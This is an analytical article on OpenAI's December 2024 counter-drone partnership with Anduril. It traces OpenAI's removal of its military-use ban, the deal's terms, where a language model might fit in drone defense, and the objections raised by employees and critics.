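# OpenAI's December 2024 partnership with Anduril on counter-drone defense

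## OpenAI's ban on military use and its removal in January 2024

On 4 December 2024, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Anduril, an American weapons maker, announced a partnership on AI for national security. The work would start with drone defense, with OpenAI's models helping detect, assess and respond to attacking aircraft, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024). Eleven months earlier, OpenAI still banned all military use in its published rules for customers.

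Those rules make up the company's usage policy, a public page that lists what people may not do with its models. Contracts make the policy binding. OpenAI's *Education terms*, for instance, incorporate the company's policies "by reference", so a customer who accepts the terms also accepts the policy. The 15 February 2023 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) applied to "all users of OpenAI's models, tools, and services", and users could lose their accounts for repeated or serious violations.

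OpenAI's usage policy places obligations mostly on its users. OpenAI writes, interprets and enforces the policy and can change it, and its changelog for the two years up to February 2023 has ten entries. The military ban therefore described which business OpenAI would turn away, and the company could withdraw it at any time. Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's Geopolitics Team for about three years and often gave feedback on these rules, recalls in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that there was "a complete prohibition on military use" when she joined in 2021.

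### The wording before and after

OpenAI replaced the text on 10 January 2024. These are the lines that matter here, from The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*:

| | Before 10 January 2024 | After |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | No "activity that has high risk of physical harm" | Don't "use our service to harm yourself or others" |
| Weapons | "weapons development", as one such activity | "develop or use weapons", as an example of harm |
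| Military use | "military and warfare", as another such activity | No mention |

The new rule on weapons is, if anything, broader than the old one, because it covers use as well as development. OpenAI removed the separate ban on military use, so armed forces became subject to the same harm-based rules as any other customer.

The size of that change depends on how strictly one reads the old wording. It appeared under a heading about physical harm, so one could argue that it covered only the dangerous part of military work. Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, read it more strictly, calling the old rule "essentially a blanket prohibition on military" in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024).

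Take a tool that finds and repairs security holes in open-source software, with the Pentagon as the customer. On Makanju's reading the old policy ruled it out because of who wanted it; on the lenient reading it was fine, since nobody gets hurt. Under the new text it is plainly allowed. Breaking into other people's systems is a different matter, because OpenAI also forbade "unauthorized activities that violate the security of any service or system". (Whether a government's order makes such an activity authorized is anyone's guess.)

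The January 2024 change also moved procurement paperwork from forbidden, or at best doubtful, to allowed. The Intercept found signs among custom ChatGPT bots that US military personnel were already using them to speed up paperwork. The new text seems to allow even an order for missiles, since buying a weapon is neither developing nor using one.

It is less clear whether the policy allows intelligence analysis. The Information pointed out that the new wording let the military have analysts use OpenAI's models to interpret data. But OpenAI also said that month that it did not allow its tools to be used for "communications surveillance", which is a large part of intelligence agencies' work. An analysis can also lead to a list of targets, and the policy's lines on harm don't specify how directly a model's output must contribute to an injury for the use to count as harm.

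The old text ruled out counter-drone systems, meaning the sensors, software and weapons or jammers that find and stop hostile drones. Under the new text, the answer depends on which part of the system is considered. Software that merges sensor data and warns an operator of an approaching drone develops no weapon and injures nobody, but the interceptor that then brings the drone down is a weapon, and it destroys property, which OpenAI also forbids its customers to do. The January wording leaves open whether a model that helps detect a drone is taking part in its destruction. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, was already warning The Intercept against separating the two.

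### How the change came out, and how OpenAI explained it

OpenAI did not announce the deletion. The changelog entry for 10 January 2024 in its *Usage policies* (2026) describes an update meant "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance" and does not mention the military. OpenAI had rewritten the whole page, but The Intercept noticed the missing words and published its report two days after the change. The year before, The Intercept had asked OpenAI whether it would enforce the ban as the Pentagon's interest grew, and OpenAI would not say.

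OpenAI first explained the change as an effort to make the policy easier to read. Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles, such as "Don't harm others", that were easy to remember and apply, now that ordinary people all over the world used its tools and could build their own versions of ChatGPT. Felix would not say whether that principle covered all military use, but repeated that nobody, including the military, was allowed to use the technology to develop or use weapons, injure people or destroy property.

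Felix gave a second explanation in a later email. OpenAI wanted to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission", and his example was a plan to build cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The company told The Washington Times (2024) that it had not been clear whether such work "would have been allowed under 'military'" in the old policy. The newspaper itself reported that OpenAI had rewritten its rules so that its work with the Defense Department could go ahead.

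The project was DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which sought software that automatically fixes vulnerabilities and defends infrastructure from cyberattack. DARPA had announced it in 2023, while the ban was still in place, and Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were also helping. At Davos on 16 January, six days after the policy change, Makanju confirmed that OpenAI was involved and mentioned early talks with the government about preventing suicide among veterans.

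OpenAI may well have rewritten the page to make it more readable, but that is a poor explanation for deleting the ban. Few readers would have found "military and warfare" confusing, and the new text gives military customers less guidance than the old one did. The DARPA project is a better explanation, but OpenAI could have accommodated it with a much smaller edit, by keeping the ban and adding an exception for defensive cybersecurity. Dropping the ban also removed the presumption against every other military use that involved no obvious weapon or injury.

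Heidy Khlaaf objected to the change. She was then engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits and had written a 2022 paper with OpenAI researchers in which they warned of the risk of military use. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) identifies her as a former OpenAI safety engineer and now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group. She argued that the old policy plainly disallowed military use, while the new one "emphasizes flexibility and compliance with the law". Much of what armies do is lawful, including weapons development, so requiring legality does little to prevent dangerous uses. Language models also make things up and carry biases, which in a military operation could lead to imprecise attacks and more civilian deaths.

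Her contrast is slightly overstated for weapons, which OpenAI continued to forbid whether or not the law did. It holds up well for other military work. A logistics plan or an intelligence summary now had to be lawful and, in some sense OpenAI did not specify, harmless. Neither condition addressed her actual worry, which was whether the model was accurate enough for the job.

Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, thought it notable that OpenAI dropped the words while AI was being used for targeting in Gaza. She also called the remaining language vague and asked how OpenAI would enforce it. Felix's refusal to say what "harm" covered supported her criticism. Shoker, who saw several of these updates from inside OpenAI, later wrote that frontier AI companies keep their policies vague and changeable because this preserves "optionality" for their leaders. This is her interpretation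 of their motives, and OpenAI has given different reasons. But the company had asked her, among others, for feedback on its military rules, and she called the 2024 language "light on specifics, to put it mildly".

### The route through Microsoft

OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare" made little difference to one group of Pentagon users even while it was in force. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud computing service, Azure. In June 2023 it began offering this access to US government customers, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Is Bringing OpenAI’s GPT-4 AI Model to US Government Agencies* (2023). An official at the Defense Technical Information Center, the part of the Pentagon that gathers and shares military research, publicly confirmed at the time that the center would experiment with the models.

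In March 2026, WIRED reported that the Pentagon had tried out OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure in 2023. WIRED relied on unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models Despite Ban*, but Microsoft confirmed that the service had been available to the government that year under Microsoft's terms. Both companies told WIRED that OpenAI's usage policy had never covered the service. WIRED also reported that some OpenAI employees learned of the January 2024 policy change from the press.

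The companies are probably right as a matter of contract, because a usage policy binds only those who accept it, and Azure customers sign with Microsoft. But OpenAI had written in 2023 that its policy applied to all users of its *models*, and GPT-4 is the same model whether OpenAI or Microsoft sells access to it. A reader of that sentence would have wrongly concluded that the Pentagon could not use GPT-4, when the ban covered OpenAI's own sales but not those of Microsoft, its biggest reseller.

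Microsoft soon began offering OpenAI's models for classified work through Azure. In May 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024), Microsoft put GPT-4 into a top-secret cloud with no internet connection, where Pentagon staff could use it once the government had accredited it. That August, Microsoft and the data company Palantir partnered to offer AI services, including GPT-4, to defense and intelligence agencies on classified networks. By April 2025, Microsoft's OpenAI service was authorized for every level of US government data classification, according to Microsoft (2025).

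### OpenAI's case for national security work

Meanwhile, OpenAI had started looking for Pentagon business under its own name. In *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military*, Lazzaro (2024) described its partnership with Carahsoft, a contractor that helps agencies buy quickly from private companies. Lazzaro remarked that OpenAI was now seeking uses it had forbidden a year before. A week later, on 24 October 2024, the company made its case publicly.

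The occasion was a National Security Memorandum on AI, which the White House released the same day. It set out how the government should use AI for national security and which guardrails should apply, and called for more chips, electricity and data centers. OpenAI (2024) welcomed the memorandum within hours in a post titled *OpenAI's approach to AI and national security*.

The argument there is roughly that AI can strengthen democratic values or undermine them, so democracies should stay ahead in developing it, guided by "freedom, fairness, and respect for human rights". OpenAI also argues that countries that share those values should learn how AI, with safeguards, can "help protect people, deter adversaries, and even prevent future conflict". It presents helping the US and its allies as part of its founding mission of spreading AI's benefits widely, and no longer as an exception to that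 mission.

The argument is weakest where it moves from wanting democracies to lead in AI to supplying them with it. Someone can want democracies to lead and still think that a particular company should stay away from weapons systems, or that its models are not reliable enough for them. OpenAI addresses neither objection in the post and relies instead on mild examples. It was helping cyber defenders through DARPA, cutting paperwork at the US Agency for International Development, and doing bioscience research with Los Alamos National Laboratory. For the future, it mentioned scientific research, logistics, translation and summarizing, and studying how to reduce civilian harm. The argument also covers deterring adversaries, which usually involves a battlefield, but none of these examples comes near one.

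OpenAI kept its limits in place. By its own summary, they barred anyone from using its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons. It said its Product Policy and National Security teams would review each proposed use against the usage policy and four values: democratic values, safety, responsibility and accountability. These values are broad enough that two honest reviewers could reach opposite conclusions about a counter-drone system, and the reviewers all worked for OpenAI. The Anduril announcement came six weeks later.

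### The policy in force in late 2026

OpenAI has revised the usage policy several times since. The version of *Usage policies* that took effect on 29 October 2025 again addressed national security, barring customers from using the services for national security or intelligence purposes "without our review and approval". The current version, which took effect on 20 November 2026, forbids "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE" (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons). The ban on procurement covers the missile order that the January 2024 version did not. The approval rule now also applies to law enforcement purposes, and customers may not automate high-stakes actions in national security without human review.

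Taken alone, those lines are stricter than anything OpenAI had published since the old ban, but in a separate passage OpenAI says it "may grant specific partners case-by-case exceptions to certain restrictions", and gives national security as its example. It first weighs the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's promises to comply. An exception covers only the approved partner and use. The customer must still preserve human judgment and accountability over high-stakes decisions, "including the use of force", and follow the national security principles that OpenAI published in July 2026. A counter-drone system is therefore forbidden unless OpenAI grants an exception, and the page does not list the partners that have received one.

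## What OpenAI and Anduril agreed to do

Palmer Luckey, who had sold his virtual reality company Oculus to Facebook for $2 billion, founded Anduril in 2017 with four others, including its chief executive, Brian Schimpf. By December 2024, its customers included the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom, according to AFP's *OpenAI to partner with military defense tech company* (2024). Del Valle's *OpenAI is partnering with defense tech company Anduril* (2024) reported that investors valued the company at $14 billion.

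### Anduril's counter-drone business

Anduril makes most of what a counter-drone system needs. Its Sentry towers carry radar, cameras and thermal imaging. Anvil, a small quadcopter, finds a hostile drone by camera and rams it on an operator's command. A later version carries explosives. Roadrunner is larger, has two jet engines and takes off vertically. Its armed version, Roadrunner-M, is an interceptor. Rosenberg's *Anduril unveils Roadrunner VTOL and C-UAS* describes landing legs that let the craft return for reuse.

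The US military was already buying this equipment. Anduril had a $200 million contract with the Marine Corps for counter-drone systems, and Albon (2024) reported another, worth $250 million, to deliver 500 Roadrunners to a Pentagon customer that the company did not name. If that contract covers nothing else, each Roadrunner costs about half a million dollars, so using one on a bird mistaken for a drone would be an expensive error.

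Anduril's Lattice software connects these products. It combines data from many of Anduril's and other companies' sensors into one picture and sends tasks to equipment and operators. In a 2020 Air Force exercise in New Mexico, Lattice took in data from military systems and detection towers, tracked simulated cruise missiles and alerted its users. When a user judged a missile to be hostile and marked it, the software suggested possible responses.

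### The announcement, clause by clause

In their joint announcement, which appears in full in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership*, the companies said their purpose was to "develop and responsibly deploy" AI "for national security missions". They then narrowed this to improving how well counter-drone systems can "detect, assess and respond to" dangerous aircraft as they approach. Axios called drone defense the "initial focus", but "initial" is Axios' word. In the announcement, the companies neither promised to limit their work to drones nor named any later work.

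Within that focus, the companies committed only to exploration. They "will explore" how AI models could combine urgent data quickly, take work off human operators, and improve "situational awareness", which is an operator's grasp of what is in the air and what it is likely to do next. They would meet this commitment even if they concluded that the models were useless. Del Valle was firmer, writing that OpenAI "will integrate its software into Anduril's counterdrone systems", as though the companies already knew that the models would be good enough.

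All three goals concern information, and none involves aiming or firing, although the word "respond" in the preceding sentence could include both. The data is "time-sensitive", meaning it soon goes out of date, as a drone's position does. CTech's *AI drives defense innovation with OpenAI and Anduril leading the way* shortened this to "sensitive data", which suggests that the data is secret rather than short-lived.

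The companies are more specific about training. They say the models "will be trained on Anduril's industry-leading library of data" about drone threats and counter-drone operations. They do not explain how, but the usual method is fine-tuning, in which engineers train a finished model further on a smaller, specialist collection. This makes sense because a general model's training data on drones is mostly public text and pictures, and probably includes few operators' logs or radar tracks. Defense One's *Can OpenAI power military drone defenses?* mentioned researchers' warnings that such models could be inaccurate in military settings, and Anduril's records might fix part of that problem. However, attackers keep changing their drones, and the records would help less with types missing from the library.

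It is unclear what else OpenAI could do with a model trained this way. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Partners With Anduril to Build AI for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024) reported that OpenAI would use the data to train software "for these defense systems". Munene's *OpenAI Joins Forces with Anduril to Boost US Drone Defense* said more broadly that OpenAI would use the data to improve its models for national security applications, which could include work for other customers. The announcement is consistent with both accounts.

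The companies also describe the threat more broadly than most headlines did, mentioning "legacy manned platforms", or crewed aircraft, alongside drones. This is probably background, since their next sentence returns to counter-drone systems. Still, shooting down a crewed aircraft, unlike a drone, usually kills people on board, and Anduril designed Roadrunner-M to hit both, as well as cruise missiles.

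The announcement spends a whole paragraph on China. The two companies call the present a "pivotal moment" in a race between the United States and China to lead in AI, and warn that America could lose the technological edge that has protected it for decades. Anduril wrote on X that "America needs to win", according to The Washington Times (2024). This argument supports giving the US military good AI in general, but it does little to show that a language model would help a soldier deal with an approaching drone. The attacks in the news at the time also came mostly from places other than China. Albon pointed to the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, and to a US intelligence finding that attacks by Iran-backed groups on Red Sea shipping had affected 65 countries.

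In the last paragraph, which is about safety, the companies say the collaboration is "subject to robust oversight" and will follow "technically-informed protocols emphasizing trust and accountability". They do not say who does the overseeing, whether that person or body is independent of them, or what the protocols require. For example, they do not say whether a person must confirm the model's identification of a drone before anyone fires at it. Schimpf comes closest to answering this when he talks about helping "military and intelligence operators to make faster, more accurate decisions", so he at least expects people to make the decisions.

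### Limits from outside the announcement

OpenAI's spokespeople described a narrower deal than the announcement did. They said it covered only the defense of US personnel and facilities and did not involve systems designed to harm others. The companies had written about protecting "U.S. and allied" forces, and Schimpf had written about gaps in air defense "across the world". A British base with Anduril equipment would seem to be covered by the announcement but not by the spokespeople's description, unless Americans are stationed there.

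WIRED later reported that OpenAI had told its staff that the partnership was narrow in scope and covered only unclassified work. If so, OpenAI could have trained only on the unclassified part of Anduril's library. That part may not be the most useful, because records of real attacks on US forces, and of how well the defenses worked, tend to be classified.

Munene reported one more assurance, that OpenAI's technology would stay out of Anduril's other weapons. He attributed it to the two companies without saying where they had made it, and it is not in their joint announcement. It fits what OpenAI's spokespeople said, but a second-hand summary is weak evidence for a binding limit. Keeping such a promise would also take some work. Lattice is the common software under nearly all of Anduril's products, so a model connected to Lattice for drone defense could be technically within reach of the others.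 Separate hardware would not settle the matter, and the companies would need a restriction in the contract or in the software itself. (Whether anyone can keep defensive uses apart from offensive ones is a larger dispute, which OpenAI's own employees soon took up.)

These limits matter because OpenAI had dropped its ban on military use in January 2024 and no longer had a general rule that would keep the work small. But the limits come from a spokesperson's description, and the companies have not published the agreement. Outsiders therefore can't check whether it contains any of these limits or whether OpenAI and Anduril could agree to change them.

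### Money and other undisclosed terms

Albon noted that the companies did not disclose whether the deal involved money. Del Valle assumed that OpenAI would benefit financially, and said it could also gain political influence because Luckey had been an early supporter of Donald Trump, who had just won the presidential election. The political benefit is plausible, but Del Valle was guessing about the financial one, since Anduril may have been paying OpenAI or each company may have been covering its own costs.

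Defense One suggested that the partnership "may be connected" to a $100 million Pentagon contract. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (2024) announced the contract on 3 December, one day before the partnership. The contract pays Anduril to expand Lattice Mesh, a network that moves data between sensors, vehicles and headquarters, including in places with poor connections. The Pentagon was already using the mesh on a small scale, and Albon reported that the contract would open it to every military service and combatant command.

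Maher (2024), in *CDAO awards Anduril $100M to scale Lattice-powered Edge Data Mesh*, described a three-year agreement for a fixed amount. GovCon Wire reported an initial payment commitment of about $33 million and an end date of November 2028, which implies a term closer to four years.

Defense One's suggestion has some support besides the timing. An Anduril spokesperson told Defense One that the companies would add OpenAI's tools to the Lattice mesh network to help operators "assess drone threats more quickly and accurately". Anduril's release on the contract, in ASDNews' *CDAO Awards Anduril Production Agreement to Deliver Edge Data Mesh* (2024), described the mesh as a source of data for generative AI, which OpenAI sells. So the contract was paying for the network that OpenAI's models would use, but this does not show that it was paying for the models. The companies do not mention the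 contract in their joint announcement.

OpenAI and Anduril have not made several other basic terms public. They have not named the bases where the military would try the software or specified which models Anduril would receive. They mention GPT-4o and o1 in the announcement, but only to introduce OpenAI. They also have not explained where the models would run. A large model normally runs in a data center, and a remote base under attack may have a poor connection to one, or none. The companies have not disclosed who could stop the work either. OpenAI might be able to withdraw its model if Anduril broke the rules, but it is unknown whether it could do so while soldiers were relying on it.

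### How a counter-drone system works, and where a language model might help

Defending against a drone takes five steps: detecting it, tracking it, identifying it, deciding what to do, and stopping it. Detection begins when radar, a radio receiver, a camera or a microphone picks something up. Small drones are hard to detect by radar because they fly low and return a weak echo, much like a bird's. A receiver can pick up the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but some drones fly a preset route and need no link.

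The system then tracks the object by joining successive readings into a path. It also has to merge the paths from different sensors, so that one drone does not show up as three. A language model is of little use in either step, because the work is arithmetic on positions, speeds and signal strengths, repeated many times a second, and conventional software does it faster and more predictably.

Identification is more promising. The object could be a bird, a hobbyist's toy, a friendly aircraft or an attacker, and the evidence might include a blurred picture, a flight schedule, a radio message from a neighboring unit and that morning's intelligence report. Language models can process the text together, and models such as GPT-4o can also interpret images. A model might flag that the object matches no scheduled flight and resembles a drone used in an attack the week before. If its answer is wrong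 and the operators believe it, they may shoot down a friendly aircraft or let an attacker through.

Someone then has to decide whether and how to act, based on how far away the drone is, what it would fall on if brought down, which friendly aircraft are nearby and what the rules on using force allow. A model could list the options with reasons, or check a proposed action against the written rules. The model has the most influence at this step, because an operator facing ten drones may accept the first option it lists.

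For the last step, CTech lists electronic jamming and counter-drones. Jamming drowns out the signals a drone depends on from its pilot or from navigation satellites. Some systems take over the radio link and land the drone. An interceptor rams the drone or explodes near it. As it closes in, it has to correct its course within fractions of a second, which is much too fast for a language model.

All of this has to happen before the drone arrives. The numbers in the following example are illustrative and do not come from OpenAI or Anduril. Suppose a drone flies straight at a base at 28 meters per second, or about 100 kilometers per hour, and the sensors first detect it 3 kilometers away. It arrives in 3,000 ÷ 28 ≈ 107 seconds. If a language model takes 10 seconds to answer a question, one answer uses 9% of the available time, and the drone covers 280 meters while the operator waits. The operator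 might need three answers in a row, such as what the object is, what the options are and whether the rules allow the chosen one. Those answers take 30 seconds, or 28% of the time, and leave the drone 2,160 meters away.

The operator has less than 107 seconds to decide, because the interceptor also needs time to reach the drone. Suppose the base wants to hit the drone at least 1 kilometer out, using an interceptor that flies at 89 meters per second, roughly Anvil's reported top speed. The interceptor needs about 11 seconds to cover that kilometer, even if it reaches full speed at once. The drone flies another 315 meters in that time, so the interceptor must leave when the drone is still 1,315 meters away. The drone reaches that point 60 seconds after the first sighting, so three model answers would take half of the time available for a decision.

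If the drone flies at 50 meters per second instead, the same calculation leaves 29 seconds. Three answers take 30 seconds, so the interceptor launches too late.

The delay matters only when someone is waiting for the answer. Lattice could query the model as soon as a track appears and show the reply when it arrives, while the operator keeps working. A small, fast model might need one second instead of ten, but OpenAI's o1 reasons at length before it answers, so it is better suited to hard math problems than to questions about a drone that is a minute away.

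The case for using a model would be stronger in a group attack. If ten drones arrive together and the operator has 60 seconds, that leaves six seconds per drone. A model that took 10 seconds to correctly pick out the two most dangerous drones would be worth waiting for. This use matches the companies' aim of reducing the burden on operators, but a group attack is also when an operator has the least time to catch a mistake.

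Some of the most plausible uses would not require a language model to respond while a drone is approaching. A model could summarize last night's sightings for the next shift, search Anduril's library for similar incidents, draft reports or help engineers improve Lattice, all of which would fit the word "explore".

### What is known of the results

The last public sign of activity came in June 2025, six months after the announcement, when The Washington Times (2025) described OpenAI as "busy at work" with Anduril without reporting what the two had built. Searches up to December 2026 found no public record of a test, use by a military unit, a contract for the joint work or an end to the partnership. This doesn't show whether the work stopped, because companies often keep military projects quiet, and an exploratory project can also end gradually or become part of a larger product without an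 announcement.

Anduril's counter-drone business grew in the meantime. In October 2025 it won an Army competition for counter-drone fire control, the software that directs weapons at a target, according to *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities* (Ames, 2025). The Army also picked Lattice to connect the counter-drone part of its battle command system. Janes reported that Lattice would merge sensor data, handle "automated fire-control capabilities" and speed up the process "from detection to defeat".

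In 2026 the U.S. Army put its purchases from Anduril under one large agreement, which by its own count replaced more than 120 separate procurement actions. According to Army Recognition, the first order, for $87 million, made Lattice the command software for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. The publication also warned that the agreement was not an immediate $20 billion purchase.

Lattice was merging sensor data and suggesting responses years before OpenAI was involved, and the Army could have chosen it for that alone, so these awards should not be counted as results of the OpenAI partnership. They do make it more important to answer the open question of whether OpenAI's models are part of Lattice. Lattice now has a larger role in directing weapons than it had in December 2024, so if the models are part of it, they are closer to those weapons too.

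This partnership is easy to confuse with a later project in which the US military would fly drones rather than defend against them. In February 2026, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* reported that OpenAI was helping two companies in a Pentagon competition to turn commanders' spoken orders into instructions for groups of drones.

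## Objections from employees and critics, and OpenAI's replies

OpenAI employees started questioning the Anduril deal on internal forums the day the companies announced it. Public knowledge of their objections comes mainly from leaks to two publications. The Washington Post reviewed internal messages that week, and The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism* summarized the Post's reporting. In March 2026, WIRED reported that a few dozen employees had joined a Slack channel about the company's military work, and OpenAI confirmed part of that account.

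Neither account measures opinion across the company. Employees content with a decision have little reason to post about it, and those who fear for their jobs may keep quiet. Some employees also defended the partnership in the same discussions.

No resignation over the Anduril deal is on public record, and accounts of the 2024 dispute don't mention a petition. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March 2026 over a later agreement with the Pentagon (NPR, 2026). In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and Google pulled out (Fortune, 2026). The objections at OpenAI were much smaller, and the deal went ahead.

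### Keeping the work to drones

Employees asked how OpenAI would stop anyone from using the technology against crewed aircraft or for other military purposes. Executives answered that the work covered only defensive systems.

The executives' assurance that the work was defensive leaves most of the employees' question open. A system that shoots down an approaching bomber is also defensive, and the companies' announcement had mentioned crewed aircraft. The executives could therefore keep their word even if what the employees feared happened. The employees had also asked what would prevent other uses, but the executives described the intended use instead.

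It would be hard to build a model that could be used only against drones. To keep a base from firing on a friendly helicopter, a model has to recognize helicopters, which means it can also help an operator target one. How the model is used depends on the software and orders around it, which Anduril and the military control.

OpenAI would then depend on its contract and on Anduril's willingness to enforce it. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, is an awkward partner for this. Fortune reported in March 2026 that he thinks the government, not a private contractor, should decide how the military uses a product. He was talking about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and he could hold that view and still honor a contract. But if a military customer wanted to use OpenAI's models more widely, Luckey would probably sympathize with the customer.

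OpenAI has since described the kind of safeguards its employees were asking about, but for a later agreement with the Pentagon. In a letter to Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) wrote that "we do not rely on these contract restrictions in isolation" and promised technical guardrails and embedded staff to watch for misuse. If it finds misuse, it will "work with the Department to remediate", which is weaker than a promise to cut off access. OpenAI has not said whether it arranged anything similar with Anduril.

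### Whether a defensive weapon is still a weapon

An OpenAI spokesperson told MIT Technology Review that the partnership "does not involve leveraging our technology to develop systems designed to harm others". Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that defensive weapons are still weapons.

Khlaaf is right on the narrow point. Under OpenAI's policy at the time, customers could not "develop or use weapons", whether or not the weapons hurt anyone, and an interceptor that rams a drone is a weapon. The spokesperson's phrase, "designed to harm others", describes a narrower ban, which an interceptor built to destroy uncrewed machines can comply with.

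Another question is whether OpenAI's part in the system counts as work on a weapon. In January 2024, before the Anduril deal, Lucy Suchman told The Intercept that OpenAI's new policy might let it "support operational infrastructures" while staying out of weapons development in the narrow sense. She thought it would be "disingenuous" to contribute to a fighting platform and deny any involvement in weapons, because a weapon is part of a larger system of people and equipment, including the command system that directs it.

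This argument could extend to nearly everything an army does, since forecasting the weather accurately and paying soldiers on time also keep weapons in use. A workable test is how directly the model's output affects whether someone fires a particular weapon at a particular target. A summary of last night's sightings affects that decision fairly indirectly, while telling an operator that the object on the screen is hostile affects it very directly. The companies had announced that they wanted to help "assess" threats, so Suchman's argument applies to the use they advertised.

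Shoker, drawing on her time at OpenAI, reaches a similar view when writing about a later drone project. She calls the trigger the "least AIish component" of an AI weapons system and advises readers to pay attention when a company calls its technology non-offensive, as Google did with its object-detection software for Project Maven. She thinks such claims may be meant to calm employees and the public, or may show that the company misunderstands how people and machines share decisions in war.

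Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* gives a technical reason for the same caution. A small computer on the kind of drone already flying in Ukraine can determine in a split second whether something is a target, while other software runs in the cloud. A large model could therefore contribute to an attack without running on the drone.

None of this shows that the deal was wrong. Counter-drone systems are usually aimed at machines on their way to kill people, and many people who would refuse to help build an attack drone would gladly help stop one. OpenAI could have given Khlaaf a better answer by admitting that it was helping with a weapon and defending that weapon, though this would have been harder to reconcile with its published policy. It would still have had to address how defense can support offense, since an airfield protected from drones is also a better base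 for launching strikes.

Al-Sibai's *OpenAI Strikes Deal With Military Contractor to Provide AI for Attack Drones* gets the purpose of the deal wrong in its headline. The article makes a better point, that helping a company that sells attack drones looks like a "glaring loophole" in a policy against harm. Gizmodo acknowledged that most of Anduril's products are defensive, but noted that it also sells the Bolt-M, a "Kamikaze" drone. OpenAI helped with such products only if its models, or what its engineers learned, were used in them, and there is no public evidence that they were.

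### Advising an operator and making the decision

According to WIRED, some employees thought OpenAI's models were too unreliable to handle a customer's card details, let alone to help soldiers in battle. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, had also expressed doubts in November 2023, saying that most commercial offerings "aren't yet technically mature enough to comply with our ethical AI principles", The Intercept reported.

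Anduril replied that the models would inform people, who would then decide. Its spokesperson told Defense One that the tools would give operators "the information they need to make better decisions". Having a person decide matters because they can catch a mistake before anyone acts on it. The comparison with card details is also imperfect, because a payment system has to get every digit right, while a warning system can be useful even with a fair number of false alarms if someone checks them.

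An example with invented numbers shows how important the checking is. Suppose a base's sensors pick up 1,000 objects in a month, 10 of which are hostile drones. A model correctly flags 95% of the hostile drones and wrongly flags 2% of everything else. On average, it flags 9.5 hostile drones (0.95 × 10) and 19.8 harmless objects (0.02 × 990). About two-thirds of its alarms are therefore false, even though it classifies about 98% of the objects correctly.

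An operator who checks every alarm still gains a lot, because only about 29 objects need a close look instead of 1,000. But if the operator fires at everything the model flags, they will shoot at twice as many harmless objects as drones, and an attacker will still get through about every two months.

People are not always good at this kind of checking. In November 2024, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a report on "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. CSET says this bias can lead knowledgeable users into "crucial and even obvious errors".

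In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) draw on similar research to explain that human control requires a person to understand what the system is doing, follow it as it happens, be able to step in, and answer for the result. They warn that time pressure can make oversight "more formal than meaningful in practice". An operator with about a minute to deal with a drone is under that kind of pressure.

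Advising and deciding are different, but the difference shrinks as operators have less time to act. The companies could have made their answer much stronger by publishing error rates for the model, for operators alone, and for the two together. The combined rate matters most, because tired operators also make mistakes. The employees were judging the models of 2024, and better models could weaken this objection more than the others, though they could also make operators less inclined to check the output.

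### Democracies and their allies

Executives also argued that giving advanced technology to democratically elected governments was crucial because authoritarian states would pursue military AI regardless. Some employees replied that the United States also arms authoritarian allies.

The employees had found a gap in the argument, because a preference for elected governments guides which customers OpenAI accepts but doesn't control where those customers, or their contractors, send the product. Luckey has described Anduril "as kind of the gun store of our allies and partners around the world", according to The Washington Times (2025), and not all of those partners are democracies. A promise to supply only democracies would have to cover every resale of the product.

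For this deal, the objection is weaker than it would be for many others. OpenAI's spokespeople said the work covered only the defense of US personnel and facilities, which would rule out foreign buyers if the contract says the same. A counter-drone system is also less useful to a government that wants to repress its own people than, say, software for mass surveillance. (A government could still use one to bring down a journalist's camera drone.)

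The executives' point about authoritarian states gives a democracy a reason to develop some military AI, but it doesn't establish which uses OpenAI should support or how good its models should be first. In its letter to Amnesty, OpenAI argued more broadly that combatants' use of AI was "increasingly unavoidable", so the question was now how to limit the harm. This is a decent argument for safeguards, but it is partly circular as an argument for taking part, since each leading company that supplies a military makes the use of AI in war harder to avoid.

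### Candor, reputation and who does the reviewing

The Decoder reported that one employee accused OpenAI of playing down what it meant to work with a weapons maker. Sam Altman's public statements partly support this. In the announcement, Altman wrote about democratic values, protecting US military personnel and keeping citizens "safe and free", but did not mention that Anduril makes weapons. After the internal criticism, he said OpenAI was "proud to help keep safe the people who risk their lives" for the country. This is a sincere enough reason to do the work, but it doesn't address what the work could lead to.

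OpenAI's reply on candor was mostly about process. It said the partnership was consistent with its policies, and WIRED described updates to staff and internal channels where they could raise concerns. These channels are useful, but their value depends on the answers employees receive. Shoker still thought in 2026 that AI companies should be "significantly more forthright" with their own employees about what they allow.

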